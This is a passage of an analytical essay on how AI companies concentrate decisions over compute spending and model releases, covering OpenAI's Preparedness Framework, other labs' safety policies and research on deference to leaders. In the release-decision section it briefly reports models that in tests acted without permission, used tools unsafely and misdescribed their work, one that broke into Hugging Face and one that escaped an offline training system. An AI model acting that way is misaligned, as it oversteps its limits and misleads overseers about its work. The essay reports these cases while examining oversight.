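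In April The Information, a technology news site, reported that Altman had excluded Friar from important financial meetings. *Things are getting weird on OpenAI's leadership team* (Nusca, 2026) reports that her absence stood out in one case because she had taken part in an earlier conversation about the same subject. *OpenAI Rift* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) mentions a meeting with a major investor about buying servers. Since August 2025 Friar had reported to Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, rather than to Altman.

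Friar reportedly doubted that revenue was growing fast enough to support $600 billion of spending. Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* (2026) reported that she also saw a risk in the company's latest funding, because much of the $122 billion was to come from Amazon and Nvidia, which sell OpenAI its computing power.

Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported (in an article republished by Mint) that OpenAI's directors had begun examining data-centre deals more closely and had questioned Altman's efforts to secure even more capacity. Friar had told colleagues that the company might be unable to pay for future contracts. But she and the board had supported the strategy of buying as much as possible until ChatGPT's growth slowed in late 2025. On this account, the directors agreed with Altman and nobody bypassed them in 2025. They became stricter after he had signed many of the contracts.

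Altman and Friar responded in a joint statement that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can", and called any suggestion of a split "ridiculous". The reports relied on anonymous sources, who may have had their own reasons for talking. But a finance chief also has strong reasons to deny a rift before a stock market listing. The quoted statement did not address who had attended which meetings, and Friar could have wanted a lot of compute and still thought Altman was buying too much. No report established that she had the power to refuse a contract and that he overrode her.

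The directors' scrutiny has not visibly reduced the total. The $856 billion projection came three months after the Journal's report, and in November Friar said OpenAI would press ahead with its US data centres (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep*, 2026). She seems to have had more influence over the listing. Altman had favoured going public in 2026 and she had reservations, but in August she told staff it would happen in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026).

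Responsibility for compute and products at OpenAI has passed to fewer people. Brockman took over the ChatGPT business in July after Simo left, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). In October the company put compute and infrastructure under one executive, Uday Ruddarraju.

Friar's reported worry looks more reasonable now than it did in April. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $50 billion at the end of September and stayed roughly flat through November, about 20% below the internal goal, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026). NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) reported that the company was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast in February.

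Even so, revenue had roughly doubled since March, and two weak months are too short a period to judge contracts that last for years. Caution also risked leaving a company short of capacity. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that some companies pulled "the risk dial too far" on data centres, but Anthropic was one of several companies that ran short in the spring of 2026.

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, spends 30% to 40% of his time on compute decisions, according to Observer's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar and Anthropic’s Krishna Rao Are Racing For Compute* (2026). That gives him the information he needs to check those decisions, but he is not an independent reviewer of any deal he helps put together.

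OpenAI's directors could in principle dismiss Altman over his spending. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) thought this unlikely after the failed attempt to remove him in 2023, and expected the directors to nudge him instead. Their most practical power is probably to refuse the next contract.

### One leader on both sides

Spending limits are based on the assumption that the buyer wants a low price. Elon Musk led both Tesla and xAI when Tesla agreed in January 2026 to invest about $2 billion in xAI. He owned a much larger fraction of xAI than of Tesla, so if Tesla overpaid, he would have gained more through xAI than he lost through Tesla.

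Tesla's shareholders had voted two months earlier on whether the company should invest in xAI. About 1.06 billion votes favoured an investment and 916 million opposed it, but 473 million abstained, which left support at about 43% of the total. The vote was advisory, and Tesla's directors had made no recommendation. Tesla said it invested on the same market terms as the other investors in xAI's funding round. This gives Tesla's shareholders meaningful protection if those investors negotiated hard and had no other reason to please Musk.

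In February SpaceX, where Musk also held most of the votes, acquired xAI by issuing new shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received about 20% of the combined company. If xAI had really been worth $150 billion, its owners would have deserved about 13% of a company worth $1.15 trillion, and the agreed terms would have moved about $80 billion to them from SpaceX's other owners. Someone with the same fraction of both companies would neither gain nor lose from the mistake. Shareholders who owned only one of the two had the most reason to care about the price, but they could not outvote Musk.

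The merger also turned Tesla's xAI shares into a small stake in SpaceX, so Tesla's investment in AI left its shareholders indirectly owning part of a rocket company.

TSMC has stricter rules for large deals with related parties, meaning companies or people with close ties to it. Before anyone signs, the audit and risk committee and then the board must see the reason for choosing that party, an independent valuation and monthly cash forecasts for the following year. The minutes must record any independent director's objection. If such a deal reaches 10% of total assets, shareholders generally must also approve it. These steps would make a bad price harder to hide, but they would do less to prevent one at a company where someone with a personal interest in the deal controls the shareholder vote.

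### Dividing up the compute

The spending limits do not apply when a company reassigns computing capacity it has already bought. Moving chips from safety research to a product, for example, requires no new contract, even though the chips may be worth billions of dollars. Brockman said in October 2025 that Altman and Simo decided OpenAI's overall split of capacity between research and products, while research leaders divided the research share.

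In a December 2026 memo, Brockman told staff that revenue would be the company's most important business measure, and that greater efficiency would let it "put compute to revenue-generating purposes". He also promised to keep prioritising safeguards. According to NTV, most projects should aim for results within about six months. Long-term research will often fail to meet that standard.

OpenAI once tried to protect a share of compute in advance. In July 2023 it promised its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years. Because the promise excluded compute secured later, it was much less generous than it sounded. On Friar's capacity figures, a fifth of the 2023 total was 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of what OpenAI had in 2025. The promise may also have covered capacity that OpenAI had ordered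 but not received, which would make the share larger.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received the promised amount, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Nobody outside the leadership could measure or enforce the promised share.

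A person who leads several companies can move chips between them. CNBC reported in June 2024 that Musk had told Nvidia to send 12,000 processors reserved for Tesla to X, his social media company, which shared computing resources with xAI. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to install them, so they would have sat in a warehouse. That may have been a good reason, but Tesla's independent directors were entitled to examine it before the chips were redirected.

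### Spare cash and powerful leaders

Michael Jensen's *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) gives the classic explanation of why managers overspend. Jensen defines free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project expected to earn more than its cost of capital. Shareholders would be better off receiving this cash, but managers gain power, and often higher pay, from running a larger company, so they are tempted to spend it on projects that lose value. His main example was the oil industry, which kept spending on exploration in the early 1980s when the expected returns no longer justified it. He argued that debt limits such spending because managers must pay cash to lenders, who can force the company into bankruptcy if it doesn't pay.

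The argument fits a company that pays for data centres out of an established and very profitable business, as Meta long did with advertising. OpenAI, by contrast, has no free cash flow to waste. Jensen expected fast-growing companies in this position to face a different check, because investors can examine their plans each time they need more money. There are signs of this at OpenAI. NTV reported in December that the company had raised only $11 billion of the $20 billion it sought in its latest round. The check is weaker when investors are also suppliers, as Nvidia and Amazon are, because they can profit from spending that an ordinary investor would oppose.

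A company that misses payments on a long compute contract may fail, just as it may if it misses payments on debt. But Jensen wanted debt to keep managers from spending money on expansion, whereas a compute contract commits the money to expansion.

Overspending is only one possible result of leaving decisions to one person. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), Adams, Almeida and Ferreira studied data from 1992 to 1999 on 336 companies in the 1998 Fortune 500. They treated chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, were the only insider on its board, or held several of the top titles. They predicted each company's performance from its other characteristics and tested whether actual performance differed more from the prediction, in either direction, when the chief executive was powerful. Stock returns varied more at companies with powerful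 chief executives. The results were better as well as worse, so the finding does not mean that powerful chief executives do more harm on average.

Averaging explains why this might happen. Suppose that n executives each estimate how much compute the company needs, with the same typical error σ and a correlation of ρ between their errors. The typical error of their average is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging four people's estimates halves the typical error if their errors are unrelated. If all four repeat the chief executive's estimate, their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1) and the group does no better than he would alone. Averaging also dilutes the judgement of a leader who is right when everyone else is wrong.

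The study can't prove that power caused the variation. Founders may be more likely to run volatile businesses, and directors may give a chief executive more freedom when the future is hard to predict. The study's sample of large, established companies also differs from today's AI developers, though several of those developers have the kind of chief executive it describes.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, made an excellent AI investment with almost no controls. In 2022 its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, put $500 million into Anthropic through Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned. FTX went bankrupt that November. John Ray, who took over the company, reported in 2023 that a handful of people had controlled it, that staff approved expenses with emoji in a chat program, and that 56 of the group's entities had never produced financial statements.

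The bankruptcy estate sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and they would have been worth far more had it waited. A board judging Bankman-Fried by his returns on this investment would have admired him, but a finance chief who could see the accounts and refuse the payment might have asked where Alameda got the money. A jury convicted him of fraud for taking billions of dollars from FTX's customers, and he had used some of that money for investments.

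## How a release decision is made and where one person can settle it

Releasing a finished model may require no new contract, so spending limits do not determine when it is released. Most leading AI companies have a separate written procedure for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's is unusually explicit about who decides.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. For each kind, a model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It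 reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

Staff first run automated tests, for which OpenAI has set warning scores in advance. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper tests, such as trials by outside experts. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report listing the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. The SAG then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards.

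The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B of the framework defines as the chief executive or a person he designates. Leadership decides whether to release the model and whether to accept the residual risk. It also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and selects its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership can decide without the SAG, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision.

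The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. But the appendix does not require the chief executive to tell the committee before he overrides the SAG, or to wait for its answer. The committee could therefore learn of a disputed release at the same time as the public. OpenAI could still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it had published for download.

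Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. This gives them modest protection, because a chief executive who overrode the SAG would find it hard to hide that from them.

### What OpenAI has published since

The April 2025 text appears to be the latest full version of the framework. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But when OpenAI classified a new model called Astra two weeks later, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version.

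OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company complies with California and European Union law. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but gives much less detail about responsibility. One subsidiary is responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland, for complying with the EU's code of practice. OpenAI Ireland's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. A model "may be approved" if its residual risk is acceptable. The document refers the reader to Appendix B for more detail but does not identify who approves the model.

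OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) added that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The conclusions "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas under the 2025 framework the SAG reviews every covered release. The new wording may just be imprecise, or it could mean that some decisions no longer reach the SAG.

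### Who decides at other companies

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists accountability among the features these policies share, but the policies differ in how clearly they identify the person accountable. The table compares OpenAI's framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the 2025 versions of four others: Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

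| Company | Who decides | Who else can veto | Where the document is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or his designee | The board, which can reverse a decision | Whether the board must hear of an override in advance |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in special cases | Whether the board can stop an ordinary release |
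| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | Nobody outside those bodies | Whether Google's chief executive can overrule them |
| Meta | Senior decision-makers, after a review by several departments | Nobody named | Who these people are and what the board does |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Nobody named, though the board has general oversight | Whether the board can stop a particular release |
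| xAI | Nobody named, though each main risk has an "owner" | Nobody named | Who approves a release |

Someone may be able to stop a release even if the company's policy doesn't say who can. Mark Zuckerberg could presumably stop one at Meta, and Elon Musk one at xAI, whatever their companies' policies contain. The same power would let them approve a release that their safety staff opposed, and an outsider could not tell from the policies whether this had happened.

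Anthropic has given its trustees better information than they had at first. Since April 2026, they have been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers, and the company must also brief them regularly.

### Deciding how dangerous a model is

Even a strict procedure depends on someone judging what the test results mean. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It did not classify the model as Critical until September 1, after more tests.

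The label mattered because the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. For a model that only seems likely to become Critical, the framework calls for extreme caution and extra safeguards but does not clearly require a halt. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and continued to evaluate the model.

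The 2025 framework had also left open what safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI worked these out in the summer of 2026, when it already knew which model would have to meet them, and by late September that model was available as GPT-6 Astra. The standard was not necessarily too low, but people with a product waiting are poorly placed to decide how strict to be.

OpenAI was cautious about Astra in one respect, because it took an uncertain result seriously instead of waiting for proof, as it had done with biology in 2025. But earlier in the summer it had not been cautious enough. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. That mistake affected testing, not a release,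 but release decisions depend on the same kind of estimate.

### Choosing the tests and the time allowed

OpenAI's framework sets no minimum time for testing, so whoever chooses the launch date may also determine how thorough the tests can be. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for its GPT-4o model into one week that spring. Employees told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

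A simple calculation illustrates what a short test can miss. Suppose that a model has a dangerous ability, that testers have the same chance of finding it each day, and that finding it takes T days on average. The probability that they find it within t days is

1 − e^(−t/T).

If testers would take 20 days on average to find a problem, a week of testing finds it about 30% of the time, and 60 days of testing finds it about 95% of the time. Nobody knows this average in advance, and more testers or better methods can reduce it. OpenAI's framework partly accounts for this by treating any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

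Leadership also controls the budget and staff for the tests. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Whichever account is right, nothing in the framework would prevent the chief executive from reorganising the people who produce the evidence for his release decisions.

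### Accepting the remaining risk

In early 2023 Google was hurrying to release Bard, a chatbot meant to compete with ChatGPT. Two of the company's reviewers recommended against the release because they believed Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements, The New York Times reported that April. Their assessment went to Jen Gennai, who led the team that reviewed products against Google's AI principles. According to the newspaper, she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to the public in March.

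Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks the reviewers had missed. She said Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether it should go ahead. She told Bloomberg she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who chose a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

If so, Gennai did not have the formal authority to launch Bard, but she had a good deal of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, because she controlled what the leaders read. The leaders may well have launched Bard anyway, and its mistakes did far less damage than the disasters that current frameworks address. Still, a leader cannot knowingly accept a risk if someone has edited out the strongest objection to it. Google could have avoided the problem by sending the leaders the reviewers' original assessment with Gennai's corrections attached.

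OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra had the opposite result. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In tests, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately described what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

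Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. So the company held back an improvement that customers would have noticed, and did so the day before its annual developer conference.

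This is good evidence that OpenAI's internal review can hold a model back, but weaker evidence that anyone could have done so against Sam Altman's wishes, because the company did not explain who made the decision. Altman may have agreed with the safety staff from the start. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach, and on September 20 another of its models had reached a public chatbot from a training system that was supposed to be offline. The delay also cost OpenAI less because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra.

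The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed is not public either. OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. There may be a good explanation, such as stronger safeguards around the released model. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI treated the two models consistently.

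### Granting exceptions

Under one explicit exception in its framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the first two.

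People can also make an exception by skipping the procedure. In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. Late that year, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had done this without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

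The test was small, and the people who ran it may not have thought of it as a release, but it gave members of the public a model that the board was supposed to examine. Nobody has shown that a single executive ordered the exception. It's just as possible that everyone involved assumed somebody else had asked for approval. Either way, the board could not refuse the test because it did not know about it. Kokotajlo said that once the board found out, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from expanding the rollout.

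OpenAI's current framework would make this harder to excuse. It covers major changes to how the company offers an existing model, as well as some powerful systems that only employees use. The SAG decides whether the framework applies in doubtful cases, but someone has to bring those cases to it first.

### Rewriting the rules

A company can also change its policy when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic had promised to delay AI development that might be dangerous. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to allow such development to continue if a competitor had already released a comparable or better model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

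The main argument for the change is that Anthropic may not make anyone safer by being the only company to stop. If a rival's equally dangerous model is already available, Anthropic prevents little harm by holding back and may lose its influence over how others behave. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the revision, also thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that people had relied on those commitments, and that breaking them makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. He still gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke the old rule.

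The argument for the revision is strongest when the rival's model is comparable and would stay on the market regardless. Neither is easy to establish. If every company adopted the same exception, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. When Anthropic relies on such a comparison, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must still approve the risk report, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

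The revision was not one person's decision, because Anthropic's previous policy required the directors to approve any changes after consulting the trust. That rule stops a chief executive from quietly rewriting the policy, but not from weakening it with the directors' agreement. In a follow-up post, Mowshowitz concluded that the new policy is a plan and not a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time, and that its value therefore depends on trust in the company.

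Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An updated threshold may correct a mistake, or it may exempt a model that would have crossed the old one. Outsiders could tell the difference more easily if companies published how their current models score against both the old and new thresholds.

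At OpenAI, one person has more control over the rules. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership then decides, as it does with releases. The chief executive can therefore change the rules meant to restrain him, unless the board reverses the decision. When the company revised the framework in 2025, it removed persuasion from the list of tracked risks. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that its other policies would handle it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, partly because the first version had included a Critical threshold for models that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

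The rules for changing the Frontier Governance Framework are stricter. OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process. The company must present material changes to the SSC and the Irish directors, and publish them with reasons within 30 days. The changes don't need approval from either body, but the company would find it difficult to make a major change without anyone noticing.

### One named decider or a committee

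Defenders of OpenAI's arrangement can reasonably object that a committee might be worse, because its members tend to leave responsibility to one another. When ten people approve a release, each can assume that another has read the test results. A single person can also act quickly when the right decision is to stop. In November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicico, 2026).

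The cases above give this objection some support. A group of leaders approved Bard, and the public never learned which of them had been decisive. The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI did not prevent the test in India.

Relying on others can also cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose a careful reviewer misses a serious danger 20% of the time. If two such reviewers work independently and either can stop the release, both miss the danger only 4% of the time. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and so misses it half the time, both miss it 25% of the time, more often than one careful reviewer would. Extra vetoes also block more safe models. If each reviewer independently refuses a safe model 10% of the time, at least one of the two will refuse it 19% of the time.

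These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a company should give each reviewer a distinct job and record each conclusion separately, not that it should remove the second reviewer. A company can have a named owner, who must make the decision, give reasons and answer for the result, without having an unchecked owner, whom nobody else can stop in time. Similarly, a surgeon is responsible for an operation, but an anaesthetist can refuse to begin it.

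OpenAI's framework assigns the decision to the chief executive and requires the company to document the reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The board can also intervene. But the chief executive can designate someone else to decide, and the framework does not require him to announce whom. If he chose the executive in charge of the product, that executive would be approving a release they wanted.

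The company could fix much of this while leaving the decision, and responsibility for it, with the chief executive. It could publish the name of whoever approved each release, and bar the chief executive from designating an approver whose pay or targets depend on the launch. If he wanted to override the SAG, he could send its recommendation and his reasons to the SSC, then wait a few days before releasing the model. Releases that the SAG supported would go ahead without this delay.

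## Why colleagues and directors go along with a leader

A director or safety officer may have full authority to refuse a contract or a release and still let it through. Sometimes they agree with the leader, or have good reason to trust someone who knows more. At other times they defer, meaning they go along with a decision against their own judgement or without forming one. They may defer because they are used to obeying authority, because agreeing benefits them, because speaking up seems useless or risky, or because the leader controls their income. These causes often act together but call for different remedies. For example, protecting objectors from dismissal does little to change the behaviour of people who never think of objecting.

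### Obedience to authority

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, began the best-known experiments on obedience in 1961. He told volunteers they were helping to study how punishment affects learning. Each volunteer acted as a "teacher" and tested a "learner", who was an actor. After every wrong answer, the experimenter told the teacher to give the learner an electric shock, 15 volts stronger than the last, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but the learner banged on the wall and then fell silent, and in later versions he screamed and demanded to be let out. When the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted replies, the last of which was "You have no other choice; you must go on."

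In the first version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of the 40 volunteers kept giving what they believed were electric shocks up to 450 volts. Psychiatrists Milgram consulted had expected about one person in a thousand to do so. *Behavioral finance in corporate governance* (Morck, 2008) applies the results to company boards, focusing on later versions in which other people openly disagreed with the experimenter.

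| Version of the experiment | Share who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | About 20% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 10% |
| Two experimenters disagree about going on | 0% |

The two fellow teachers were also actors. One walked out at 150 volts and the other refused to continue at 210. In the version with two experimenters, the experimenters were similar in age and height. At 150 volts one of them began to argue that the shocks should stop, and every volunteer sided with him.

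Critics doubt that the volunteers were as obedient as they looked. Gina Perry, a psychologist who examined Milgram's records, reported in 2012 that only about half of the volunteers had fully believed the shocks were real, and that 66% of those who did had disobeyed. Others may have trusted a scientist at a famous university not to let anyone come to harm. Milgram's defenders reply that researchers in many countries have repeated the experiment, mostly with similar results. Thomas Blass, Milgram's biographer, found average obedience of 61% in American studies and 66% elsewhere, although individual studies ranged from 28% to 91%.

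In 2006 Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, repeated part of the experiment. For ethical reasons he stopped the volunteers at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to leave. 70% of them were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in the matching version of Milgram's study. When Burger had another teacher refuse early on, 63% were still ready to continue, which was not a statistically significant drop. Milgram had used two refusers and had them quit later, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but one dissenting colleague may help less than Milgram's 10% suggests.

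Professionals at work can be just as obedient. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling had a stranger posing as a doctor telephone nurses and order what looked like an overdose of an unfamiliar drug, against hospital rules. Of 22 nurses, 21 were about to give it. When other researchers tried something similar in 1977 with a well-known drug, and let the nurses talk to colleagues, only 2 of 18 went along. Engineers are probably also better able to refuse an order when they understand a model's risks and can discuss them with colleagues.

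### A rival authority in the boardroom

Economists usually worry that managers will serve themselves instead of shareholders, as in Jensen's account of overspending. Morck describes the opposite failure, which he calls a type II agency problem, where someone loyally serves another person although society would be better off if they thought for themselves. Directors owe a legal duty to shareholders, but the shareholders are far away and the chief executive is in the room. Milgram's volunteers were likewise more likely to obey when the experimenter was in the room and when they could not see the person they were told to hurt.

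Morck argues that boards should recreate the conditions that led people to disobey in laboratory experiments. Independent directors would act as the peers who refuse, and a non-executive chair could act as a rival authority. Committees that meet without the chief executive would resemble the sessions in which the experimenter left the room.

Some evidence supports Morck. Boards with more independent directors are more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results. Chief executives who also hold the titles of chairman and president are less likely to lose their jobs in the same circumstances. But Morck acknowledges that nobody has found a clear link between independent directors and a company's long-term performance. He suspects that many of these directors are independent only in name. The Higgs Report, a British review, found that chief executives had recruited almost half of such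 directors through personal contacts or friendships, and that only 4% had gone through a formal interview.

Fogel, Ma and Morck (2026), in *Powerful Independent Directors*, looked instead at how powerful independent directors were, measured by their professional connections. Companies with more powerful independent directors made fewer acquisitions that destroyed value, kept less free cash flow, manipulated their earnings less and held chief executives more accountable. Well-connected directors may be able to get information from elsewhere, and colleagues may take their objections more seriously. Such directors may also prefer to join companies that are already well run, which would explain part of this pattern.

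Deference can also be reasonable. A person who assumes that the leader has already done the research may save effort by copying the leader's conclusion. Economists call a chain of such copying an information cascade. A cascade would explain why Milgram's volunteers started to think for themselves when a second expert disagreed. Morck thinks cascades are only part of the explanation, because the volunteers themselves talked about loyalty and duty. He also cites a 1976 study in which schoolboys obeyed an instruction to turn a noise generator up to a level marked as carrying a 50% risk of damage to their own hearing, even though that risk gave them strong reason to think first.

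By Morck's standard, the boards of some AI companies are badly designed. Elon Musk is both chairman and chief executive of SpaceX, and Anthropic's chair is the sister of its chief executive. Anthropic comes closer to Morck's model on releases, because its Responsible Scaling Officer has to judge the risk assessment alongside the chief executive. But Milgram's two experimenters appeared to be equals. If staff see the officer as the chief executive's subordinate, a disagreement between the two may not make anyone else feel free to speak.

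Morck also recognises that a board needs to restrain a leader who is making an obvious mistake without stopping one who has seen something others have missed. Directors often cannot tell which kind of leader they have, and a chair who opposes everything would tell them no more than one who opposes nothing.

### Why a boss's opinion comes back to him

People may tell a boss what he already thinks even if they feel no urge to obey him. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that a sensible attempt to reward hard work can cause this.

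Suppose a chief executive wants to know how much compute the company will need in five years and has only a rough estimate. An analyst could produce a better one, but only through careful work that he cannot observe, and nobody will know the right answer in time to base her bonus on it. He can, however, compare her estimate with his. Because both are estimating the same thing, a careful estimate will usually be closer to his than a careless one, so rewarding closeness encourages her to do the careful work.

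The trouble starts when she learns something about his opinion. She now earns the most by predicting his estimate, and the truth matters to her only as a clue to what he thinks. A simplified version of the argument shows how far this distorts her answer. Let a be the variance of the error in her own estimate, b the variance of the error in his, and c the variance of the error in the hint she has about his view. If these errors are independent and she has nothing else to go on, an honest analyst would still give the hint some weight, because the boss knows something too. That weight is

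a/(a + b + c).

An analyst who wants to match the boss gives the hint a weight of

(a + b)/(a + b + c).

The difference between them is b/(a + b + c), which increases with b, so the distortion is greatest when the boss's own estimate is poor.

If he has announced his opinion to the whole company, c is zero and she repeats his opinion. Suppose he has called for 12 gigawatts, she estimates 6 from her own work, and the two estimates are equally reliable. The best combined estimate is 9, but she reports 12. He may then take her answer as independent confirmation and become more certain.

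Prendergast concluded that a company may do better to give up this kind of performance pay so that its employees stay honest, and that the wish to conform tends to centralise decisions. The model also suggests a simpler precaution, which is for the boss to keep his opinion to himself until everyone else has answered. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* objects that real bosses who like agreement usually make their views plain. One explanation it offers is that investors and directors may think less of a chief executive whose staff disagree with him, so he gains from making sure his staff know what to say.

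Ewerhart and Schmitz questioned how general the problem is in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (2000), which showed that a suitably designed contract can induce the worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. But few companies are likely to write contracts that precise. *Yes Men in Tournaments*, by Nyman and Cummins, modelled employees using private information to make investment decisions, and found that ordinary competition for promotion can also produce yes men. All three results are mathematical, so they explain how conformity could arise but don't measure how much of it there is.

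Prendergast's argument depends on nobody finding out the truth soon enough, which is often the case in AI safety. If a company delays a model because a reviewer thought it dangerous, nobody learns what the model would have done, so the reviewer can never prove that the delay was justified. Compute forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, but by then the forecasters may have changed jobs. A company can weaken the incentive to go along by judging reviewers on the quality of their tests and reasoning, and preferably someone other than the executive who wants the launch would do the judging.

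### Why people keep quiet

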